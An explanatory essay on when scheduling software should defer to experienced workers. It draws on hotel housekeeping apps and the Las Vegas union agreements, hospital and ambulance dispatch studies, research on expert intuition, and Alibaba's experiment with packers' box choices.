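# When algorithmic task schedulers should defer to experienced workers' judgment

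## What schedulers optimize and what experienced workers know

A task scheduler is software that assigns tasks, people, places or times, usually by optimizing a measured goal such as travel time or labor hours. Hotels use schedulers to decide which room a housekeeper cleans next, warehouses to place staff, hospitals to fill shifts and operating rooms, and ride-hail companies to match drivers with trips. Workers often know things about their work that the software has no record of. They also have habits, preferences and blind spots, so an experienced worker's disagreement with the schedule is, by itself, weak evidence that the schedule is wrong.

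A scheduler defers when it uses a worker's choice instead of its own, for one decision or a whole class of decisions. Whether deference improves the work depends on what the software leaves out and how well the worker judges it. A worker can be right that the schedule ignores something and still make a worse choice than the scheduler would.

### A scheduler with three rooms

For example, a hotel attendant might start at the linen closet at 10:00 with three rooms to clean, A, B and C. Each room takes 30 minutes. With the cart, the walk from the closet takes 1 minute to A, 2 to B and 5 to C. A and B are 2 minutes apart, B and C are 3, and A and C are 4. The front desk has promised C for 11:10, B for 11:40 and A for 11:50.

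To compare one order with another the scheduler needs a single number, so somebody at the hotel has to decide how bad lateness is next to walking. Suppose they count a minute of lateness as twice as bad as a minute of walking:

cost = minutes walked + 2 × minutes late, added up over the three rooms

Three rooms allow six orders, few enough to check by hand. The last column of the table applies to a complication described below.

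| Order | Minutes walked | Minutes late | Cost | Cost if A stays occupied until 10:45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 8 | 0 | 8 | 170 |
| B, C, A | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 11 | 1 | 13 | 25 |
| A, B, C | 6 | 26 | 58 | 160 |
| B, A, C | 8 | 28 | 64 | 86 |

The shortest walk is A, B, C, but room C would then be 26 minutes late. The scheduler therefore picks A, C, B, which has an objective value of 8.

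Suppose the guest in A told the attendant the evening before that he would sleep in and leave at 10:45, but nobody entered this into the scheduler. If the attendant follows the schedule and waits at the door, B and C both run about 40 minutes late and the true cost is 170. The best order is now B, C, A, with a cost of 9. The guest's plan is private information, meaning a fact relevant to the decision that the worker knows but the scheduler's data lacks. Entering that fact would help, but a faster computer would not, because the software already has the best answer to the problem it received.

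This example is small, though, which makes the attendant's judgment look better than it would on a larger problem. Ten rooms can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, and fifteen in 1.3 trillion. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* that many textbook scheduling problems are "NP-hard". Roughly, this means that no known method always finds the best answer quickly once the problem gets large. Software handles this with approximations and clever search. People mostly can't search at that scale, and an attendant who rearranges fifteen rooms because of one sleeping guest may fix that room but make the schedule worse for the other fourteen. Ideally, the software would include what she knows about the guest in its search.

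### Tacit knowledge and three gaps

Some knowledge is harder to type into a scheduler. It is usually called tacit knowledge, a term from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher of science. "We can know more than we can tell," Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension*. Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) makes the argument more clearly, starting with the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist can ride perfectly well even though she may not know how she keeps her balance, or may have an entirely wrong idea of it. She relies on many small muscular acts while attending to the ride. If she turned her full attention to those acts, she could no longer ride properly.

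Polanyi argues that people can teach skills they cannot fully state, but only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to fill in what the instructions leave out. Lists of symptoms, for example, are useless to medical students until the students have learned to apply them at the bedside. He grants that observers can sometimes work out parts of a skill, for example by studying a worker's movements, and that this helps in training. But it never yields the whole skill, because the pupil still has to find the knack of putting the parts together.

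Polanyi went on to find a tacit element in practically all knowledge, but Thornton (2020), in *Tacit knowledge*, thinks this stretches the idea too far. Thornton limits tacit knowledge to practical knowledge that is tied to a context and that a person can demonstrate on the spot but cannot convey in words alone. One of his examples is the Polynesian navigators who crossed two or three hundred miles of open sea in small canoes. They could do it only in the waters and winds they knew, and on dry land they could not explain how. The tie to a context matters for scheduling because an attendant's feel for her own floor may be of little use in a different hotel.

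In talk about work the term has a looser sense: what a practitioner knows and uses in doing the work but has not written down, or cannot fully put into words. That covers a good deal which is not tacit by Polanyi's standard. The attendant can tell anyone who asks about the guest in room A. It helps to separate three gaps between a schedule and the work it describes:

- Facts nobody recorded, such as the sleeping guest.
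- Constraints nobody stated. People honor a rule or a priority that never made it into the scheduler's goal, or that went in with a wording that misses its purpose.
- Skill in carrying out the task, which is the only one of the three that is tacit in the strict sense.

### Operating-room clerks

The first two gaps both appeared at a Canadian hospital. In *A Quality of Mercy Is Not Trained*, Bhardwaj and Faraj (2025) followed the hospital's staff and a local developer as they built a system to predict how long operations take and cut "wasted" operating-room time. The researchers sat in on 23 design and coordination meetings, shadowed the scheduling clerks for 82 hours, held 36 formal and 20 informal interviews, and read 478 pages of design documents.

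Shadowing showed that clerks knew which surgeons overbooked, which finished early and which insisted on a particular sequence, and that they built the day around that. They read requests for signs that a patient was not ready for surgery. When a cancellation came, they distinguished a patient who would hardly mind from one who had arranged childcare or travelled a long way. In the meetings, however, one surgeon said of the clerks, "They just fill the slots," and surgeons described scheduling as applying rules they had already set.

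One clerk said that a surgeon always puts down 2.5 hours and always takes at least 3.5 or 4. Part of the reason is that some surgeons chose procedure codes that got the room equipped as they liked, even though those codes carried shorter average times. Specialties also disagreed about whether recorded durations included preparation or anesthesia. The developers were training their model on these records.

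This gap looks fixable. The surgeon regularly overruns, and a model given her name and accurate finishing times could learn the pattern much as the clerk did. Another example from the study is harder to fix. The hospital is a trauma center, so emergencies displace planned operations, and the system compensated by giving priority to "previously cancelled" patients. But it counted only cancellations made on the day of surgery, so a man who had chartered a plane to get there lost his slot without getting the label. The clerks understood the rule's purpose, while the software applied it only as written. In other cases, the stated priorities conflicted. Administrators ranked patients by waiting time, but a nurse manager asked whether someone who had waited almost a year should really go ahead of a cancer case. More data won't settle that question, so someone with the authority to decide it must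 do so.

Bhardwaj and Faraj showed that the clerks knew things the system's design left out. They did not compare the clerks' schedules with the system's on overruns, cancellations or harm to patients, so the study does not show how much better the clerks' schedules were. They treat the clerks' discretion mostly as a form of care, but discretion also allows favoritism, and it was reasonable for the designers to want consistency and transparency.

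### Ambulance dispatchers

A control room in Wales better illustrates the gap in skill. A critical care clinician and an allocator, who helps coordinate the teams, monitor every emergency call in the country, nearly 2,000 a day. They pick out about 15 that warrant a specialist team able to give intensive care at the scene. Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026) studied this work in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* to find out where an algorithm might help before anyone built one. Their researcher spent over 50 hours immersed in the work and about 50 more in discussions and meetings, then recorded 22 hours of detailed observation across day and night shifts, coding each exchange by its purpose. Exchanges occurred every two minutes on average. The most common kind was an update from one colleague to the other about the general state of calls and teams, usually unprompted.

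Staff make up to three decisions about each call. They first decide whether to view it, which means opening it from its single line in a list, then whether to interrogate it by listening in or contacting someone at the scene, and finally whether to dispatch a team. They view over half of all calls, reach the dispatch decision for fewer than 2 percent, and send a team to fewer than 1 percent.

Staff make that last decision using a lot of information that no system holds. An ambulance crew's recorded skills and equipment frequently differ from what the crew really has, and staff know the difference. They also know which team began its shift with an equipment problem and when a busy team is likely to be free. In principle someone could enter all this, but conditions change daily and sometimes hourly. Wilson and colleagues judged that constant data entry would be too burdensome and would take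 attention away from clinical decisions.

Questioning a caller takes skill, because some facts aren't recorded until someone knows to ask for them. A clinician who hears a baby crying in the background of a choking call asks at once whether the baby is the patient. After a road accident, she might ask how far away the cyclist ended up or whether the van is dented.

The dispatchers strongly agreed that an algorithm should help only early in the process, and the researchers settled on the first decision, whether to view a call. On a busy day the list can hold 250 calls, and fewer than 50 fit on the screen. The information at this stage is uniform text in one system, and a bad suggestion leads to little more than a look at the wrong call. Staff said that at dispatch they would want to check what the algorithm had picked up and from where, but would have no time. A colleague, by contrast, can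 defend a judgment in a few words. The resulting design shows a simple score within the existing list.

These are opinions about a system the staff had to imagine, and the study didn't test any algorithm. The dispatchers may underestimate what software could do with a live call, and they have an interest in continuing to make the big decision themselves. Their point about equipment seems stronger, since a model can't use information it never receives. The study also doesn't suggest that adding human judgment always helps. The service had earlier let ordinary call-takers flag cases for the specialists, but it dropped the feature because the flags missed too many suitable calls and raised too many false alarms.

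### When a worker's judgment deserves trust

Psychologists have argued about expert judgment and formulas since 1954, when Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the two, mostly with clinical psychologists as the experts. The formulas forecast better in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) recounts this history and reports a later analysis of 136 such comparisons. Formulas did better in 63, humans did better in 8, and the two did about equally well in 65.

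Meehl himself allowed for an exception, now known as the broken-leg case. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone learns that he has just broken his leg, any sensible person drops the prediction. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare in the data. The sleeping guest in room A is the same kind of exception.

The broken-leg example is convincing because anyone can check the leg, and a broken leg clearly prevents a trip to the cinema. Most reasons for overruling a formula are harder to check, and their effects are less certain. Workers who treat every hunch as equally conclusive will overrule the formula constantly and probably end up with a record like that of Meehl's clinicians.

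Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about intuition, since Kahneman had spent much of his career studying its errors and Klein had spent much of his studying its successes, beginning with fire commanders. They found that they mostly agreed. In their joint account, an intuitive judgment deserves trust when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular, with stable links between cues a person could notice and what happens next. The person must also have had a real chance to learn those links through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

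Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they could not explain how. By going through specific incidents with them, researchers identified a set of cues, which then went into a training program. Some of the cues were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. So people can sometimes put seemingly tacit knowledge into words, at least in part, if someone makes the effort to draw it out.

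Confidence in a judgment is a poor guide to its accuracy. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but his feeling of certainty remained.

In the field studies, each job meets the two conditions for some decisions but not for others. A clerk who predicts that a surgeon will overrun sees the same surgeons repeatedly and learns by evening whether the prediction was right. The same clerk may seldom learn whether a postponed patient got worse while waiting. The Welsh clinicians spend most of their shifts on field teams, so they find out what the patients who got a team needed. They hear much less about the calls they passed over, and Wilson and colleagues say that a reliable set of missed cases would be difficult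 and costly to assemble. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness fractionated expertise and think it is the norm among professionals. If they are right, whether a scheduler defers should depend on the kind of decision rather than on the worker's job title or length of service.

The same article also says that algorithms clearly beat people in environments with only weak regularities, where a formula's consistency helps, and in highly predictable ones, where people fail mainly through lapses of attention. But algorithms have requirements, including a low chance that changing conditions will make them obsolete and a reliable, measurable criterion of success, which the Canadian hospital had not agreed on.

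### Levels of deference

A scheduler can leave more or less room for the worker. With the three rooms, the arrangements look like this:

- Under a fixed instruction, the attendant receives A, C, B and has to follow it. The hotel may add enforcement, a setting that prevents or limits departures, for instance by hiding room C until she has closed A. Her choices are to wait at the door or to break the rule.
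- With self-sequencing, the scheduler gives her the three rooms and she picks the order.
- An override with a reason lets her replace A, C, B through a permitted route if she enters why, say "A occupied until 10:45". Other people can check the reason later, and the scheduler can use it at once for the remaining rooms.
- Advice only means that the scheduler displays an order or a score and she decides, with no explanation owed. The Welsh call score is of this kind.
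- In asking first, the scheduler puts a question to her before it commits, such as whether A is empty. This needs some way of telling which cases are worth a question, a problem close to learning to defer, in which a model learns case by case whether to act itself or pass the decision to a person.

A deviation is any departure from the scheduler's instruction, and an override is a deviation made through a permitted route. Many organizations track only how often deviations happen, usually with the adherence rate, which is the share of instructions that workers carry out as given. This rate drops by the same amount whether a hotel attendant puts off a room because the guest is asleep or because she dislikes the room.

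A company's stated division of control between scheduler and worker may not match how it works in practice. Liu and colleagues, who study how learned models and conventional solvers share control of a schedule, count a model's output as binding when it fixes or removes choices and nothing later in the process can restore them. They treat who in the organization has the right to decide as a separate question. The same test can be applied to workers. If a hotel's handbook allows overrides but the attendant's handset has no button for one, she is working under a fixed instruction. Liu and colleagues also treat the different divisions of control as alternative designs suited to different settings, and argue that a better model does not by itself justify giving the model more authority over the schedule that is issued.

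## Hotel housekeeping: who decides the order of the rooms

HotSOS Housekeeping, an app that Amadeus sells to hotels in many countries, tells housekeepers which room to clean next. It often replaces a paper list of rooms that each housekeeper got in the morning and cleaned in the order she chose. Housekeepers in several American cities have tried to get that choice back, and in late 2022 those on the Las Vegas Strip largely succeeded.

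The fullest account of working with the app is *More Stress, Fewer Breaks*, for which Proof News reporter Rebecca Plevin spoke to three housekeepers. The article is undated but most likely appeared in early 2026, because it places a Senate hearing of October 9, 2025 in "last fall" and was online by May 20, 2026. That day, the outlet's editor, Angwin, described it in *AI Isn’t Just Taking Jobs. It’s Transforming Them* as the latest in a series that began "this year" and had already produced two other stories, which also fits that estimate.

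### How HotSOS ranks rooms

The app uses live checkouts, early check-in requests and guests' VIP status to rank the rooms that need cleaning. Housekeepers tap their devices when they start and finish each room. The number of upcoming rooms they can see depends on the hotel. At the Philadelphia Marriott Downtown, the subject of The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hotel housekeeping on demand* (2018), they usually saw a few at most, so they couldn't plan a route.

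Hotels have good reason to rank rooms this way, because someone can walk in at any moment looking for a room, and a quick turnaround may decide whether the hotel gets the booking. The housekeeper upstairs can't see who is waiting in the lobby, so each side knows something the other doesn't. When the Philadelphia hotel still used paper, it called her cell phone to tell her about waiting guests.

Proof News does not list distance among the inputs. In the earlier three-room example, ranking the rooms by promised time alone gives the order C, B, A, which takes 10 minutes of walking. The order A, C, B also meets every promised time and takes 8 minutes. The saving is small there, but it could be larger in a hotel like the Philadelphia Marriott, which has 23 floors and fills a city block. Elsa Roldan, a 64-year-old housekeeper on the Las Vegas Strip, told Proof News that she sometimes spent 20 minutes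 travelling through her hotel, pushing her cart onto crowded elevators to reach rooms that guests had checked out of.

The order of the rooms matters more because of the daily quota, which hotels count in credits. Luz Nuñez, who works at a resort near Palm Springs, has to earn 420 credits a day. Each credit is roughly one minute she is expected to spend in a room, so her quota amounts to about seven hours of cleaning. Managers may question workers who regularly fall short. An eight-hour shift with two ten-minute breaks would leave 40 minutes for everything else, and one trip as long as Roldan's would use half of that. Nuñez says she now logs her break in the app but keeps working, a little more slowly.

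Credit systems vary, but under some union contracts one credit stands for about one room. In *Working Together*, Spektor, Fox and colleagues (2025) give the example of 14 credits a day, with extra credits for checkouts, trashed rooms, large suites and travel between floors. The hotel then absorbs the travel time, because a housekeeper who has to change floors is required to clean fewer rooms. Without travel credits, much of the burden of a long walk falls on the housekeeper, and managers have less reason to notice when a schedule includes many long walks.

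### What housekeepers say the app misses

Before the app, Kat Payne started her mornings at the Philadelphia Marriott with occupied rooms, because they are quicker to clean and because guests who go out for the day like to come back to a clean room. Then she cleaned the rooms whose guests had checked out. The app often sent her to occupied rooms much later, and guests who had seen housekeepers working on the floor all day complained that she had skipped them. Her colleague Edith Santos, who had worked there for 24 years, used to clean a room once she had seen the guest leave. The app could not detect that the guest had left, and could send a housekeeper to the far end of the floor, where a different guest wanted her to come back later.

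Payne's order has a drawback too, because it leaves the checkouts until last, and arriving guests are waiting for those rooms. As with the Canadian hospital's waiting list, someone in charge has to set the priority.

Some records support the complaint about walking. UNITE HERE, a union of hotel and other hospitality workers, asked more than a hundred housekeepers to write down their daily assignments. *Written Statement of UNITE HERE* (Aramayo, 2025), submitted to the Senate, describes one who had 11 rooms, five on one floor and six on another. She could have changed floors once, but the software had her alternate between the floors four times and switch wings three more times, with a cart that weighs several hundred pounds. The same example appears in an earlier statement to the Senate (UNITE HERE, 2023). It was probably an unusually bad day, and neither statement gives an average across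 the logs.

The logs also included days with the checkouts bunched at the start. A checkout needs fresh linen and a deep clean, while a "stayover", where the guest remains another night, is lighter work. Housekeepers who choose their own order usually alternate the two so that they can recover between heavy rooms. A scheduler could easily do the same, since the hotel knows which guests are leaving, but someone has to program it to alternate them.

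Dirt is harder for a scheduler to account for. Nuñez mentioned children who wet the bed and festival guests who leave glitter on the carpet. "The phone doesn't know how dirty the room is," she said. Nobody knows until someone opens the door, although a hotel could predict part of it. In *Designing for Wellbeing* (Spektor, Fox and colleagues, 2023), housekeepers described checkouts that had gone four days without service, which take far longer to clean than the standard time. Hotels already record the number of days since the last cleaning, and the housekeepers suggested showing it next to each room.

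Spare time was useful in ways that a quota doesn't measure. When Nuñez found a do-not-disturb sign, she could once spend the extra minutes on her next room, dusting behind the headboard and above the mirrors. Now she logs the sign and another room appears in her queue. The hotel gets more rooms cleaned this way, though possibly less thoroughly.

The third housekeeper in the Proof News article, who gave only her last name, Flores, thinks the app is useful. She likes having her assignments in one list and being able to reach her supervisor easily, and she uses the app to request bedsheets. She hurries to a room when the app tells her to and doesn't seem to mind. Getting linen was harder with the paper system. Spektor and colleagues heard that housekeepers used to run between closets looking for supplies, and even took them from each other. An app can't fix a linen shortage, but it gives the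 housekeeper a record of why the room isn't finished. The features Flores likes would work just as well if she chose the order of her rooms.

### The reject button

Spektor and colleagues asked housekeepers how they would redesign such an app. Between 2020 and 2022 they worked with 75 unionized housekeepers, all women, who used a widely sold product given the pseudonym UpKeep. Sixty-nine took part in three 90-minute workshops. Five particularly fluent users then joined prototyping sessions. In the first session, each described her workarounds and proposed new features. The researchers turned these ideas into mock-up screens and, in a second session, asked her what would happen if she really used them.

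Every participant wanted to choose the order in which she cleaned her rooms, but most used a version of the UpKeep app that did not let them. According to the researchers, UpKeep already had this feature, but most hotels had not turned it on.

Another initially promising idea was for the app to send a housekeeper requests that she could accept or reject, instead of adding rooms directly to her list. After seeing a mock-up, participants concluded that they could not realistically press "reject" without fear of losing their jobs. They also had to consider their coworkers. "If I don't do it, someone else has to," one said. The researchers add that rooms turned down by senior housekeepers could end up with junior ones.

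This matters for any scheduler that relies on overrides. Housekeepers who disagree with their assignments every day may still rarely press a reject button because they are afraid to speak up, and a hotel could wrongly conclude from the few rejections that the assignments are fine.

Choosing the order of rooms is less risky for a housekeeper than refusing one. She still cleans every room on her list, no colleague gets extra work, and there is no record of her saying no to a supervisor. The participants also found ways for housekeepers to report problems without refusing a room. In one mock-up, the housekeeper marks a room as not completed and gives the reason, such as a guest who declined service. If supplies are missing, she taps pictures of them, and the app sends a request for each item to whoever handles it. Even reporting can be socially difficult, and one housekeeper hesitated to report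 missing linen because coworkers would have to "run around like crazy" to fix it. The participants thought a real right to reject work might be suitable for overtime, where people already have more choice.

The researchers worked with a hotel workers' union, whose leaders and analysts recruited the participants. Most were already active in changing their workplaces, and they understood the app better than many of their colleagues. People chosen this way are likely to care more than most about control over their work, so their unanimous wish to choose the order of their rooms may not hold for all housekeepers. Flores might have been happy with the list as it was. The recruitment probably strengthens the finding about rejection, because union activists have more protection than most hotel workers and more practice in arguing with managers. If they would not press the button, a new hire at a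 non-union hotel seems even less likely to. Still, this is a prediction by a handful of people looking at mock-ups, and the researchers did not watch anyone use a real button.

### A hotel where housekeepers choose

In May 2023, Spektor and colleagues spent three days at a mid-sized West Coast hotel where the union contract gives housekeepers the right to choose the order in which they clean rooms. They interviewed 60 people, 37 of them housekeepers. The hotel's version of UpKeep did not directly support choosing the order, so the hotel gave every room the same number of priority points, and a housekeeper taps "come back later" until she reaches the room she wants. The software still issues a sequence, as it does elsewhere, but the contract lets her ignore it.

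Experienced housekeepers used this freedom to respond to guests, plan their routes and spread out the difficult rooms. They also told the researchers that they sometimes cleaned several rooms before marking any of them complete, which managers disliked. Logging each room takes time, and their hands are often wet or gloved. But the front desk can't give a room to a waiting guest until it is marked as clean. Supervisors therefore let the housekeepers choose the order but insist that they log each room as they finish it. This seems reasonable, because the housekeepers know more about their routes and the front desk needs to know which rooms are ready.

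The hotel also had a person assign extra work during the day, which most hotels leave to software. The dispatcher, whom the researchers call Dana, recognized 38 housekeepers by voice and knew their seniority and their sections of the building. She kept track of credits in her head while replacing do-not-disturb rooms with rooms from a list of 33 unassigned ones. Her knowledge clearly helped, but she was also a bottleneck. Three times, the researchers listened over the phone as one housekeeper ran to a replacement room and found another do-not-disturb sign. Several workers complained that dispatch was slow and that their requests seemed to go unanswered. A better scheduler could take over some of Dana's counting and leave her the decisions that depend on knowing the housekeepers.

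The app also changed how colleagues dealt with each other. Anyone could enter a request, which the software would assign to somebody, and some workers felt torn about giving their peers tasks this way. Some would rather fetch a pillow themselves than enter a request for it. This resembles the worry about the reject button, and suggests that hotels should ask who has to do the work after a housekeeper uses a feature, as well as whether she is allowed to use it.

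*From Rhythms to Stop, Drop and Roll* (2025), a conference paper on hotel housekeeping, says an app's effect on workers' discretion depends on three things: the point at which the software enters the work, how uncertain the tasks are, and how frequent or prominent they are. The choice of the next room comes up many times a day, and its consequences depend on guests whom nobody can fully predict. By that account, a housekeeper would strongly feel the loss of control over this choice. The paper's model is based on qualitative data, so it doesn't estimate the size of these effects.

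### The Las Vegas agreements

Roldan's hotel started using HotSOS in 2019. That year the Culinary Union, the UNITE HERE affiliate which represents about 60,000 hospitality workers in Las Vegas and Reno, took its complaints about the app to the biggest employers on the Strip. The union already had some leverage from 2018 contract language that requires employers to give up to six months' notice of new technology and negotiate before they introduce it (Harrison, 2026, *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win*).

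The dispute lasted three years. At about a dozen meetings, housekeepers told hotel managers what their days were like. Ted Pappageorge, the union's secretary-treasurer, says they showed that attendants were crisscrossing the hotels and that the companies were losing efficiency. Harrison adds that the housekeepers had gathered their own data. Neither says how far the attendants walked or how much time they lost. Still, the argument was sensible because it treated the walking as a waste of the hotels' money as well as a hardship for the staff.

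The union reached agreements with major Strip employers in late 2022. It has not named the hotels, although its newsletters refer to a long fight with MGM Resorts over HotSOS. According to union officials and Roldan, the terms include the following:

- A software feature keeps housekeepers mostly near their stations, meaning the blocks of rooms they regularly clean.
- Housekeepers can clean their assigned rooms in the order they choose.
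- A housekeeper who sees a vacant room that isn't on her list can clean it.

The union also got the app's GPS tracking turned off, but the app still times how long Roldan takes to clean a room and get to the next one. Similar agreements now cover the city's other casino resorts where the union has members, and UNITE HERE has used the Las Vegas wording as a starting point elsewhere.

The station feature shows that the software could take location into account. Amadeus told The Philadelphia Inquirer in 2018 that each hotel can adapt the app to its needs, and Aramayo likewise blames bad sequences on "management decisions (or indecisions)". So some of the zigzagging came from settings that managers could have changed without giving housekeepers any say over the order.

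The vacant-room rule goes further than self-sequencing because it lets the housekeeper change which rooms she cleans. It uses what she can see before any system records it. Fortune described Marriott housekeepers who went back and forth between floors while ignoring messy rooms just down the hall, and the rule would let them clean one of those rooms. But two housekeepers might count on the same room, or one might clean a room that nobody needs that night while one promised to a guest waits. Public accounts of the agreements do not explain how hotels handle these problems, whether the extra room earns credits, or what happens when a VIP arrives early.

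Choosing the order also can't help much if the rooms are far apart. Culinary Union (2023) surveyed 1,846 housekeepers at MGM, Caesars and Wynn hotels on the Strip between April and August 2023, after the first agreements. Ninety-five percent said their employer did not lower their quota to make up for excessive travel between floors and towers. Maria Luisa Martinez, who worked at the Paris casino, said the company now rarely had her clean occupied rooms every day, so it sent her from floor to floor to find enough checkouts. Of those surveyed, 77 percent said they had turned down a guest who asked them to clean a room because the company had not assigned it to them. That seems to conflict with the freedom to use their own judgment, but the question set no time limit, so some of these refusals may date from before the agreements, and they involved occupied rooms rather than vacant ones. The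 union published the survey during contract talks, less than two weeks after its members had authorized a strike, so it had good reason to emphasize problems.

Pappageorge later said in Vegas PBS's *Technology’s impact on Vegas Unions* that workload, fixed stations and daily cleaning had been strike issues in those talks. The resulting contracts lowered room quotas and gave housekeepers a right to work in set areas, according to the Culinary Union's *Victory! Tentative agreement reached with MGM Resorts, Caesars Entertainment, & Wynn Resorts!*. Those changes may matter more to a housekeeper like Martinez than the right to choose the order of the rooms.

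### Productivity before and after

Amadeus claims in a promotional video that HotSOS Housekeeping raised productivity "by double digits" and saves hotels an average of $166 per room per year. Its calculation counts extra rooms cleaned, incidents prevented and paper no longer printed. The saving is about 45 cents per room per day, which is believable, but Amadeus sells the product and did not respond to Proof News' request for comment. Host Hotels and Resorts, a part owner of the Philadelphia Marriott, told investors in 2017 that productivity was up and that a technology tool was helping it deploy housekeepers more efficiently. When Vegas PBS asked Pappageorge whether the app got more rooms cleaned, he said the union didn't think so, but he gave no figures either.

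There appears to be no published before-and-after measurement of either the app's introduction or the Las Vegas agreements, so it is unknown whether letting housekeepers choose the order of their rooms again made the hotels faster or slower, or whether it reduced injuries. Both sides could be partly right, since the app may get VIP rooms ready sooner while making housekeepers walk further and rest less. A count of rooms per shift would show little of this, because the quota largely fixes that number in advance.

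The app's timestamps would also need careful interpretation, because they would show Nuñez on a break while she was working and a housekeeper who logs three rooms at once finishing them all in the same minute. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Algorithmic Management in Hotel Housekeeping* describes research on the adoption and effects of these systems as limited, and the foundation has awarded $75,000 for interviews and a national survey. A survey could compare hotels that allow self-sequencing with hotels that don't, but it would be a poor way to find out how long guests on the Strip waited for a room in 2021. If the hotels there kept their app data from before and after the agreements, they could compare the waits themselves.

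## Alibaba's packers: an algorithm that anticipates deviations

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, has run a controlled comparison, which the hotels lack. Packers in its warehouses sometimes rejected the box the software chose and took a larger one. In 2018 researchers tested a new algorithm that predicted these switches and suggested a larger box from the start. Packing became slightly faster, though it is harder to tell whether the packers had been right to switch.

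### How software chooses a box

Packing software decides which items go together, what order to pack them in and which box to use. Mathematicians call the underlying problem bin packing. In the classical version, the items are cuboids, the boxes come in fixed sizes and the goal is to use as few boxes as possible, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Novel Bin Design Problem and High Performance Algorithm*. They worked at Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics division, and say that packing accounts for a large part of the cost of e-commerce logistics.

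One simple way to pick a box is to try the smallest first and move up in size until the items fit. *Stable bin packing of non-convex 3D objects with a robot manipulator* (2018) describes a test of this method on 1,000 simulated orders of three to five items, with five box sizes. The program found a workable plan for every order, in 8.5 seconds on average. The plans were for a robot arm, though, and a person may find them hard to follow.

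Conventional packing algorithms concentrate on volume utilization, the share of the box that the goods fill. A fuller box saves cardboard but leaves less room for error. A cuboid can sit in a box in six orientations without tilting, so three items have 216 combinations of orientations and five have 7,776, not counting where each item goes. Many of these will work in a roomy box, but perhaps only a few will in a tight one, and a packer who turns the second item the wrong way may not find out until the fifth won't go in. She then has to take things out and start again, and volume utilization doesn't account for that time.

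The prescribed sequence can also go against habit. In the study *Towards Effective Human-AI Teams* (2019), people packing flat shapes tended to place the larger objects first and put them in the corners. Their sequences stayed similar even with more objects to pack. An algorithm might start with a small object if that fills the box better.

### Why packers took a different box

Alibaba's packers deviated from the software's instructions on 5.8 percent of packages, according to Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*. Usually they switched to a larger box, which took longer and used more material. The researchers identify two types of deviation:

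- In an information deviation, the packer has private information and a better solution than the algorithm's.
- In a complexity deviation, the packer dislikes the instruction, can't carry it out precisely or uses her discretion not to.

For example, a packer might choose a smaller box for a winter coat because she sees that it squashes down, or a larger box for wine glasses to leave room for padding. Both would be information deviations. If she has seven oddly shaped items and gives up on the prescribed arrangement after two attempts, that is a complexity deviation. This second type includes packers who can't make a difficult plan work as well as those who would rather not try.

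A compact box can still be badly packed. *HERB* (2025), a paper on teaching software to pack by learning from people, describes a simple rule that placed the bulkiest groceries first, including egg cartons, bread and bottles of bleach. The boxes started out compact, but the base was unstable and later items fell out. A packer would be right to reject such a plan, even if her own used more cardboard.

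Sun and colleagues therefore distinguish the two types by what the packer knows and what she is willing or able to do. The type is hard to judge for a single package, because the warehouse record shows which box she used but not her reason. A successful switch to a smaller box is fairly strong evidence of an information deviation, because the goods fit and the algorithm had missed that. A switch to a larger box is ambiguous, since she may have been protecting the glasses or avoiding a difficult packing arrangement.

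The contents of an order offer a little evidence about why packers deviate. Miller (2020) reports in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that workers may stray from the instructions when an order has many items or unusual shapes. This suggests that they deviate because the order is complex. But length, width and height also describe unusual shapes poorly, so packers probably know more than the algorithm about these items.

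### Changing the instruction in advance

The revised algorithm deals only with switches to larger boxes. In outline, it works like this:

1. The software works out a packing instruction for the order.
2. A machine-learning model predicts whether the packer is likely to switch to a larger box.
3. If a switch is likely, the order becomes a "targeted package" and the software changes the instruction to allow a larger box. Other orders keep the original instruction.
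4. The packer receives the instruction and can still choose a different box.

*Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a general mathematical form of this idea, with examples such as driver assistance and home thermostats. The software recommends an action r in a situation x. The person then takes an action a, which may be different, with probability P(a | r, x). A good recommendation is one that leads to a low cost on average, given how people respond to it. For packing, the cost should also depend on r, because a packer loses time if she tries a small box before taking a larger one:

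expected cost of recommending r = sum over every possible a of P(a | r, x) × cost(a, r, x)

A conventional packing algorithm in effect assumes that a always equals r.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an order takes 60 seconds to pack in the small box and 55 in the medium one. The medium box uses extra cardboard worth 15 seconds of labor, which brings its total to 70. If the packer tries the small box, gives up and moves everything to the medium one, the total is 110. With a 30 percent chance of a switch, the average total for recommending the small box is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 110 = 75, so the software should recommend the medium box. With a 5 percent chance, the average is only 62.5, so the software should keep recommending the small box. The two options break even at 20 percent, assuming that packers always accept the medium box.

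### Two weeks in 2018

The experiment ran from August 27 to September 9, 2018, and covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to an earlier summary of the same paper by Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022). The researchers randomly assigned each order, rather than each worker, to the new algorithm or to Alibaba's original one, so both groups could include fast and slow packers.

For targeted packages, packers switched to a larger box 29.5 percent of the time with the original algorithm and 23.8 percent with the new one. The average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5 percent.

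The drop in switching seems too small to account for all of the time saved. Packers made about 6 fewer switches per 100 targeted packages, so each avoided switch would have to save roughly 80 percent of the time it takes to pack an average package. This is possible if packers often fill one box and then have to start over. *Computing Policies That Account For The Effects Of Human Agent Uncertainty* (2021) gives a similar example of a packer who misjudges the size of an order and has to repack it in a larger box. But a roomier box is probably also quicker for packers who would have followed the original instruction, and some of the saving likely came from them.

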